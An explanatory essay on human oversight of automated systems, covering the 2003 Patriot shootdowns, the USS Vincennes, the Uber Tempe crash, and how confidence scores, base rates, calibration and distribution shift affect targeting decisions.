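If the system fires after 10 seconds, even the quickest check ends too late. If it fires after 60 seconds, an officer with an easy case finishes with 47 seconds to spare, but one with a difficult case finishes 3 seconds too late. So the veto fails first in the ambiguous cases, which are the ones it exists for. An officer could press the button after 3 seconds without checking anything, but would then also stop the battery from firing at real missiles.

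### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board thought the classification rules, which covered many such missiles from around the world, should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have.

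The battery's crew checked the aircraft by sending an electronic identification request, but got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault its own crew didn't know about. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted identification mode because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. If the battery's crew had waited longer to fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

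The British account gives the crew about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. Less than 10 seconds would have left the crew almost no chance of finding the mistake. A minute would have allowed time for a check, but their main check depended on a broken transponder and they had little else to consult. It is also unclear which design failed, because the Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the army's use of automatic mode.

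After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, according to Hawley, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

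The standby order was meant to add consent to a veto system, but it did not separate getting ready to fire from agreeing to fire. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias, and he doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. Hawley's argument is stronger than the board's because, although the director could have been more careful, the effect of his control depended on a mode he either didn't know about or had forgotten under pressure.

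The army board criticised "rote drills" in training and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing as saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had atrophied. The British board found that the crew was fully trained, but that the training covered recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Both Hawley and the British board report that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

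More training of the same kind would probably not have helped, since crews who were good at the drills took their skill as proof that they were ready for combat. Hawley also blames decisions others made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers assumed that operators would catch these errors, and nobody tested whether they could. The army tended to put inexperienced people in the key crew positions.

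The Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably so. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's operating method suited a heavy missile attack, but with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions.

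The army responded by adding oversight to engagement decisions, teaching crews to question the system's classifications, and testing a larger command post to replace the two people in a van who had been making the engagement decisions. During a 2006 test of the new software and command post, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and in 2017 he wrote that they continued in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. A more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait may be another case. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most accounts blame a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, but that anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

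### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggests that the crew misread the computer and passed the misreading up to the captain. Writers on automation often say instead that the crew overrode correct information from the computer, which fits the report less well.

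The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. After learning of the airliner, the captain had less than five minutes to decide. A crew member identified it as an F-14 fighter because his equipment registered a military identification code, which the airliner was not sending. The equipment detected replies at a set distance, which he had to change by hand as the target moved. He had first set it around the airfield, and the code may have come from another aircraft there.

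The ship's Aegis combat system had the right altitude throughout. But as the airliner came within about 15 miles, an officer began reporting that it was descending, and three others in the control room believed the same. The airliner was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew also thought it was flying at the speed of a fighter, when it was flying slowly and climbing. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

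This was a consent design, since Aegis waited for the captain's order and did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Requiring his consent did not protect the passengers, because he relied on what his crew told him about the display and could not check every report during a gun battle.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the false altitude was decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered its warnings, and an attacker could have struck from the actual altitude. He may be right, though he was also defending an officer whose conduct he found reasonable. He still recommended exploring a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, and further work on Aegis displays to help with rapid decisions. Crew members had been working out the trend under stress from changing numbers, a subtraction that a computer does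 more reliably.

### Cars, the SAE levels and the Tempe crash

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose J3016 standard defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
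| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and intervenes at any moment |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and stops safely if it has to | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not take over |

The biggest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may make a mistake without warning, so the driver has to notice it unaided. At Level 3 the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the driver in time to take over. SAE assigns levels by what the designers intend the system to do, so a prototype robotaxi can count as Level 4 even though its test operator has to watch the road as closely as a Level 2 driver.

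On the night of 18 March 2018, a prototype self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

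The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and not to alert the operator during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after.

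By the time the operator looked up, it was too late to stop the car. On that road it could brake to a stop from 45 mph in about 22 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Allowing 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver to react, she would have had to see Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

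It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Mackworth's volunteers got worse after half an hour, but the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, so that kind of fatigue is a poor explanation. Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one five months before the crash, according to *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (Streetsblog California, 2019). It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system drove. That left one person as the main protection if the system failed, as its makers expected it sometimes would.

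Level 3 cars avoid some of this by giving the driver notice. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, requires the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after it asks the driver to take over, except in a severe failure, and then to stop if nobody responds. In 2025, Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 system in Germany that could drive at up to 95 km/h, at which speed a car travels about 260 metres in 10 seconds. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed more than 10 seconds to take over, so the automatic stop is essential.

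Robotaxis have no driver but still sometimes need a person's help. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and the waiting cars had added to the congestion. A consent design that works for one car at a time can fail when a single event triggers many requests at once. Here the cars could wait for an answer, so the backlog delayed other road users but did not kill anyone.

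### Responsibility without authority

In each of these accidents, someone had to answer for an outcome that a machine or other people had largely determined. Engineers who study the division of work call this a mismatch between authority, meaning the functions that a person or machine performs, and responsibility, meaning the outcomes a person has to answer for. Airline pilots have worked with such a mismatch for decades, because they remain responsible for the flight while the autopilot controls much of it.

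In Tempe the mismatch had legal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had broken a plain rule by looking away from the road. But Uber had decided that the car would not brake hard or warn her in the second after it detected the danger.

American air defence policy has long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. Hawley complains that nobody defined this clearly, and that officials consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crew's presence may even do harm if it persuades officials that someone is checking the system.

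One response is to look for mismatches before building anything. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett and colleagues modelled several ways of dividing work between airline pilots and their automation, counted the mismatches in each, and simulated flights to estimate the pilots' workload. A designer needs both results, because asking pilots to check everything the autopilot does would give them more say over what they are accountable for, but might leave them too busy to check any of it properly.

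Another response is to return authority to people. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each engagement. This removed the risk of a battery firing by itself. Hawley points out that it also effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive faster than anyone could get approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not test the new rule.

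Designers can instead give the machine more of the work that people do badly. After the Tempe crash, Uber made changes that don't depend on the operator looking up in time. It made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of a collision it couldn't avoid.

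A legislature can also move the responsibility. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and places duties on the company behind the system. The person becomes answerable again a set period after a request to take over. This suits a car on a mapped road better than a weapon, since the American doctrine of 2026 keeps commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use.

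That leaves the design of the job. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and that certification should expose them before the Pentagon awards a contract. Patriot's record partly supports this. Commanders could change its procedures during a war, but their standby order did not change what the launchers did when they returned to ready. Hawley adds that the military usually leaves serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is little time or money for a redesign. After the 2006 test, the request to release the new Patriot software mostly left out the crews' difficulties.

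## What a machine's probability means for a target

Patriot's testers knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but a crew could not tell from this which classification to doubt. Newer targeting software attaches a confidence score to each label. A score of 0.87 next to "launcher" doesn't necessarily mean that about 87 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers, though a commander may assume so. The actual share depends partly on how many launchers are in the area, which the score doesn't show.

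### From the sensor to the flag

A camera or radar records the village as a grid of numbers. Target recognition software then works in two stages, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes for radar images. It first finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, then a classifier assigns each part to a category such as "launcher" or "lorry". The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. To train it, engineers run it on images that people have already labelled and adjust the parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of software that identifies a missile by how closely the object matches those labelled "missile" in the training data.

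For each part of the image, the classifier computes one raw number per category. A common formula called softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 4 for launcher, 2 for lorry and 0 for tank, the three powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. These total 63, so the launcher's score is 54.6/63, or 0.87. If the vehicle is a crane and the model has no category for cranes, the three scores still add up to 1, and one of them may be high.

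Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe such a classifier as an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. They compare training to fitting a curve through scattered points. The curve usually runs near the truth where the points are close together, but it may be far off where there are few. It gives a value for every input, and nothing about a value shows whether it is a guess.

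Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold. The vehicle under the net appears as a flag on the analyst's screen if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is raised to 0.9, although the image and the model are the same. A higher threshold means fewer false flags but more missed launchers. An empty screen is also weak evidence that an area is clear, because object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out.

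### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. It flags 90 percent of the launchers, or 18, and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980 vehicles, or 49. The analyst therefore sees 67 flags, and only 18 of them are launchers.

| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Flagged launchers ÷ all launchers | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
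| Specificity | Unflagged other vehicles ÷ all other vehicles | 931 ÷ 980 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged launchers ÷ all flagged vehicles | 18 ÷ 67 = 27% |

An approver looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Suppliers can more easily quote sensitivity and specificity because they can measure both without knowing how common launchers are where the customer will use the software. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly.

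The positive predictive value is low because launchers are rare. Even a small error rate among 980 harmless vehicles produces more flags than a high success rate among 20 launchers. If b is the base rate, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

With the same detector and more launchers, the flags become much more reliable.

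| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A force that tests its software on a range where half the vehicles are launchers could truthfully report that 95 percent of flags were right. On roads where only 2 percent of vehicles are launchers, nearly three-quarters of the software's flags would be wrong. For 90 percent of flags to be right there, the software could wrongly flag only 2 of the 980 other vehicles in every 1,000, a specificity of 99.8 percent. The base rate can be much lower than 2 percent. In Iraq in 2003, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the aircraft would have been right in fewer than 1 flag in 200.

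Nobody knows the exact base rate in a village, and it changes when the enemy moves, but an approver can ask for a range. If intelligence officers think 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles are launchers, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 15 to 49 percent. An "error rate" in press reports, such as those about Israel's Lavender system, is hard to interpret unless the report specifies whether it is a share of the people the software flagged or of everyone it examined.

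The 27 percent is an average over all 67 flags. A flag with a score of 0.99 is probably more reliable than one with 0.81, but how much more depends on calibration.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90 percent

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In symbols, P(correct | score = s) = s for every score s. To check this, testers collect many predictions with known answers, group them by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. If half the predictions average 0.9 and are right 75 percent of the time, and the other half average 0.6 and are right 55 percent of the time, the error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

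Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. Software that gave all 1,000 vehicles a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, since 2 percent of them are launchers, but it would not help anyone find a launcher.

Training does not guarantee calibration. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example of a neural network that scores whether an image contains a vehicle, and its scores are too close to 0 and 1. Researchers had long found networks to be overconfident in this way, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite in newer vision models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a model called ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094 because its scores were too low. An older, less accurate model had an error of 0.038. An approver therefore can't correct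 a machine's scores by slightly lowering all of them.

Engineers can often repair calibration on familiar data with temperature scaling. They divide the raw numbers by one constant, the temperature, chosen so that scores match results on a labelled test set. With a temperature of 2, the raw numbers 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the launcher's score falls from 0.87 to 0.67. "Launcher" is still the top category, so the model makes as many mistakes as before. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

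Calibration on one set of images may not carry over to another, even if launchers and lorries look the same in both. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on images, half of which show launchers, so that a score of 0.9 on those images means a 90 percent probability of a launcher, or odds of 9 to 1. In the village, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher before anyone looks are 20 to 980. Multiplying 9 by 20/980 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16 percent. The software still displays 0.9 unless someone has corrected the score for the local base rate.

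A calibration figure also depends on what testers counted as correct. Many count a detection as correct if the box the software draws overlaps the true position enough. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that this test breaks down for people who appear extremely small in infrared images from drones. The same model can then look well or badly calibrated depending on the scoring rule.

### From a probability to a decision

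Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not settle whether to strike. That also depends on how bad a wrong strike would be and how much a right one would achieve. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target, B the benefit of striking if it is, and H the harm of striking if it isn't. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of a strike is pB − (1 − p)H. This is positive only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

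p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the approver should act only when the probability that the target is valid is above 0.9. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A flag that is right 27 percent of the time would justify a strike only if the benefit of a right strike were more than about 2.7 times the harm of a wrong one. The threshold for striking is separate from the threshold at which the software raises a flag. A low flag threshold may be sensible if a flag only sends an analyst to look, but it would be reckless if people treated the flag as a recommendation to fire.

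The formula makes the approver's assumptions explicit, but H and B are still judgments, because there is no common unit for dead civilians and destroyed launchers. The law has its own rule for doubt about whether someone is a civilian, and a favourable ratio can't override it. The formula also leaves out any harm a correct strike does to bystanders. If a strike would do them harm C whatever the vehicle is, the threshold rises to (H + C) ÷ (H + B). When C is greater than B, the threshold is above 1, so even certainty that the vehicle is a launcher would not justify the strike.

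The formula's biggest omission is the option to wait and look again. Suppose the benefit of a correct strike (B) is 1 and the harm of a mistaken one (H) is 9, so the threshold is 0.9, and the approver puts the probability at 0.95. Striking now has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. If a drone could fly lower and establish for certain what the vehicle is, the approver would strike only if it was a launcher, and the expected value would be 0.95 times the chance that it was still there. Waiting is better if that chance is above about 53 percent. A second look that could be wrong would be worth less, and there may be no time for one. An approver who is offered only "approve" and "reject" may not think of waiting.

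### When conditions differ from the training data

These calculations all assume that the detector performs in the field as it did in testing. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the conditions in which it is used, can make that assumption badly wrong. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different, and its users might not notice that it was performing worse.

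*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how far a model's accuracy at recognising vehicles in radar images can drop in unfamiliar scenes. Shaya trained ConvNeXt to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from those two scenes, but only 22.8 percent of the time on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya trained and tested the model on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still named the right type 75.6 percent of the time in the training scenes, because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles.

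Removing the background instead raised accuracy in the new scenes only to 30.8 percent, so misleading backgrounds explain a small part of the drop. A model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images also failed in the new scenes. The study is a single-author preprint that tested only two main models. Even so, a supplier who reported only the 96.8 percent figure would have hidden the problem.

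Shaya also tested the effect of gaps in the training data. A vehicle's radar image changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down. The model was trained on 30 types of vehicle at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on another 10 only at 15. On those 10 at 60 degrees, it was right 9 percent of the time, and it labelled 89.5 percent of the images as one of the 30 familiar types. It was right about 69 percent of the time on the familiar types, so a user could easily have thought it competent at that angle. Shaya describes the mistakes as confident, but the experiment measured only the names the model assigned, not its scores. The proposed safeguard is still sensible. The software has the angle of every image, so it can refer a vehicle to an analyst whenever the nearest training example of a candidate type is at a very different angle.

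Recalibration may not solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the traditional methods need labelled data, and nobody has labels for a new battlefield until someone has checked vehicles on the ground. An old correction can make calibration worse. When Hekler and colleagues severely degraded photographs with effects such as noise and blur, one recalibrated model had a larger calibration error than it had without recalibration. The correction had probably raised scores that were too low on clear photographs, and the model's accuracy then fell on the degraded ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a driving study in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the software still located objects less accurately. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports that several methods for combining optical and radar images gave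 scores that were too high in cloudy areas, even though the images are combined partly to help with cloud.

The data may also be out of date. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a site that gets a high score because it resembles places an enemy operated from in earlier conflicts. Civilians have since started using such places to move supplies. The software has matched the pattern correctly, but the pattern now means something else. They also describe software that looks for unusual behaviour and misses a slow change because it only flags sharp departures from the norm.

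An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. The ICRC warns that deception can quickly make training data obsolete. A high score for a good decoy launcher is justified in one sense, because the decoy looks like a launcher. If testers never included decoys, their figures don't cover the mistake the enemy is trying hardest to cause. Probasco and colleagues add that armed forces hide their most valuable and often rare equipment, so engineers may have few images of the targets that matter most.

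Wrong labels are harder to detect, because they can affect the test as well as the training. If analysts labelled a certain type of crane as a launcher in both sets of images, the model would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. The model's probabilities could then be well calibrated to the labels even though it misidentified the cranes. Even when analysts label honestly, a single label for each image can hide their doubt. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts such data with data that records how annotators divided. If six analysts call a blurred vehicle a launcher and four call it a lorry, storing only "launcher" removes the disagreement that an approver would want to know about.

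### Several sources with one mistake

Commanders usually want a second source before a strike, with good reason. The detector in the earlier example flags 90 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles, so a flag is 18 times as likely for a launcher. One flag raises the odds of a launcher from 20:980 to 18:49, or the 27 percent probability found earlier. A second flag from an independent sensor with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 87 percent. A third such flag raises it to 99 percent.

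These figures are right only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose the second sensor misidentifies half of the vehicles that the first misidentified, perhaps because the same net covers them, but still recognises 90 percent of launchers. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the probability is 40 percent instead of 87. If the second source is an analyst's report that repeats the software's label, it adds no information, and the probability stays at 27 percent.

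In a headquarters, a commander can easily see three entries that agree but all come from one image. Software labels a vehicle, an analyst copies the label into a report, and a second program reads the report and raises the vehicle's priority. The ICRC warns of "cascading errors" that pass from one function to the next, and Probasco and colleagues describe how a single sensor that floods the data from one area can lead people and computers to give it too much weight. On the Vincennes, four people believed that the airliner was descending. If three of them had only heard it from the fourth, the captain had one reading of the display instead of four. So an approver has to find out which sensor and image each source started from, as well as how many sources agree.

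Whether errors are independent also matters when software has to be right many times in a row. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that classifies 95 percent of images correctly but needs 30 images to cover one large item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. If the errors tend to occur together on the same few items, fewer items will be affected. Errors can accumulate in the same way in a target file that depends on a long series of automated steps, even if each step looks reliable.

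### Language models that state their own confidence

Companies have also advertised military decision support systems that use large language models to summarise reports and propose courses of action. A user who asks such a system how confident it is may get the answer "90 percent", but the system produces that figure differently from the way the image classifier produces its score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the answer is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

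According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), some small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. The best large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. It scored them with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better: an answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 percent gives an expected score of 0.1875.

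Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than a random guesser reporting honest probabilities would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was also one of the newest, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. In the GPT-5 family, the lowest reasoning setting did worst, but the highest did no better than the standard one.

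The study's claim that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weaker than it sounds, because the two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and that score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A volunteer who took the test provides better evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ. The volunteer was right only 70.5 percent of the time, against 82.7 percent for the most accurate model, but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost as good as the model's, by giving lower probabilities to doubtful answers. Results from one person and 200 questions about things like marbles in mugs can't establish how well a model would judge an intelligence report.

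A model's stated confidence can be useful for ranking even if the percentages are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to resolve. They removed 13 in an audit and had it attempt the remaining 87. A randomly chosen problem that it resolved has about a 71 percent chance of having a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that it didn't, compared with 50 percent if the ratings were random. A staff with fifty machine-written assessments and time to check ten could use a ranking of that quality to decide which to check. Before putting the percentages into the threshold formula, they would need to compare them with results on similar assessments.

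### Identifications, forecasts and plans

Such a comparison is possible only if someone can eventually find out whether the assessment was right. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College bases his argument about trust on this point. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he accepts past reliability as a reasonable basis for trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), a longer study, he gives the example of a tank. People can check the sensor data to confirm that software has identified one correctly, but they cannot know in advance whether a course of action it proposes will work. Even the result may not show whether the proposal was right, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a chance correlation can succeed.

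Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring people closer to, and mysteries, such as what an enemy commander intends, which have no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its surroundings. It has representational fit if it presents the relevant information accurately and intelligibly, inferential fit if it produces plausible explanations that suit the context, and adaptive fit if feedback from each decision improves the next one. In his example, software flags armoured vehicles in a valley because their spacing suits neither attack nor defence. The staff consider whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, then look for radio signals and supply lorries that would support either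 idea.

This describes careful staff work well, but it is a weak basis for approving a particular strike. Pfaff compares the trust he has in mind to a predator's trust in its senses, since a predator need not catch everything it chases. But a commander who hits the wrong vehicle can't undo it, whereas a predator that misses can try again. Fit also has no agreed scale, so two officers could disagree about it and have no way to settle the matter. The checks on an identification are less dependable than the tank example suggests, because the sensor data may be the same blurred image that misled the software, and a strike may destroy the evidence.

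Identifications and forecasts also differ less sharply than Pfaff claims. Weather forecasters make enough predictions to check whether it rains on 90 percent of the days when they give a 90 percent chance of rain. Probasco and colleagues suggest making other forecasts more like this. Instead of displaying a 90 percent chance of an uprising, software could report that unrest followed within a set number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. An officer can then examine those cases and ask how many there were. If there were only ten, the 90 percent figure is based on nine cases of unrest, perhaps in countries unlike the one in question. Plans are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the alternatives.

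A single display can combine all of these claims. In an ICRC example, future software might report 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, then recommend striking it with long-range artillery. The vehicle's type and side are identifications, the threat is a forecast, and the artillery strike is a plan. If the first three claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 95 percent for all three to be true with a probability of 85 percent. An approver who sees only the combined figure can't tell whether the doubt is about the vehicle's type, which a closer look might settle, or about what its crew will do next.

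## How decision makers understand probabilities

In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, Daniel Eichler, an American military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, imagine a soldier on patrol who sends a pocket-sized drone down the trail ahead of his platoon. Fifteen minutes later, his tablet alerts him to three men a kilometre away and coming closer. The software estimates a 59 percent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. The tablet gives him the options of investigating further, passing the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinating a strike. Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to treat 59 percent as a coin toss, and others to think it is well over half and therefore "bound to happen".

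Reading 59 percent as a coin toss is a less dangerous mistake than reading it as a certainty, which may lead a soldier to call in a strike. Both 50 and 59 percent are far below a strike threshold such as 90 percent, and both are good reasons to look again.

Eichler and Thompson also worry that soldiers might misread probabilities and abandon targeting software after a surprising result. Many people made this mistake with a well-known forecast of the 2016 American presidential election, which gave Donald Trump about a 30 percent chance. They took this to mean that he could not win, then blamed the forecast when he did, although a single surprise can't show that a 70 percent forecast was wrong.

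### What the 59 percent refers to

Eichler and Thompson explain the number by writing that "59 times out of 100 the group will be deemed hostile". That is how often someone would label such a group hostile, but the soldier needs to know how often such a group is hostile. If analysts labelled 59 groups in 100 hostile, were wrong about 20 of those and missed no hostile groups, only 39 would really be hostile. The wording may be a slip, but software trained on analysts' labels does learn to predict those labels.

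The soldier also can't tell from the screen whether the 59 percent figure applies to the group or to each man. If each man independently had a 59 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one was hostile would be 93 percent, and the chance that all three were would be 21 percent. Men who walk together are probably on the same side, which brings both figures closer to 59 percent.

The decision maker also needs to know what "hostile" means. It might mean that the men carry weapons, that they belong to the enemy, or that his orders allow him to fire. He needs to know how many groups with a similar score turned out to be hostile, and whether anyone checked this in places like the one he is in. He also needs to know what evidence the software has already used. Eichler and Thompson suggest that he might know how local fighters dress. But the software has already used the men's appearance,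 and if that included their clothes, he would be counting the same clue twice.

He probably has time to find some of this out. Walking at 5 kilometres an hour, the men would need 12 minutes to reach the platoon if it stayed where it was.

Older equipment gave operators less to interpret. In the U.S. Army's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making*, an army researcher recalls that radar operators could see dots approaching and "knew what a dot meant". He says that when software combines many faint signals, operators can't always tell why it classifies something as a tank or with what confidence.

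### Ignoring the base rate, or getting it wrong

Much of the research on how professionals interpret such numbers comes from medicine, where a doctor must judge how likely a positive test is to be correct, just as an analyst must with a flag on a screen. Someone who neglects the base rate may give an answer close to the test's sensitivity. For the detector in the village example, that answer would be about 90 percent, when the correct one is 27 percent.

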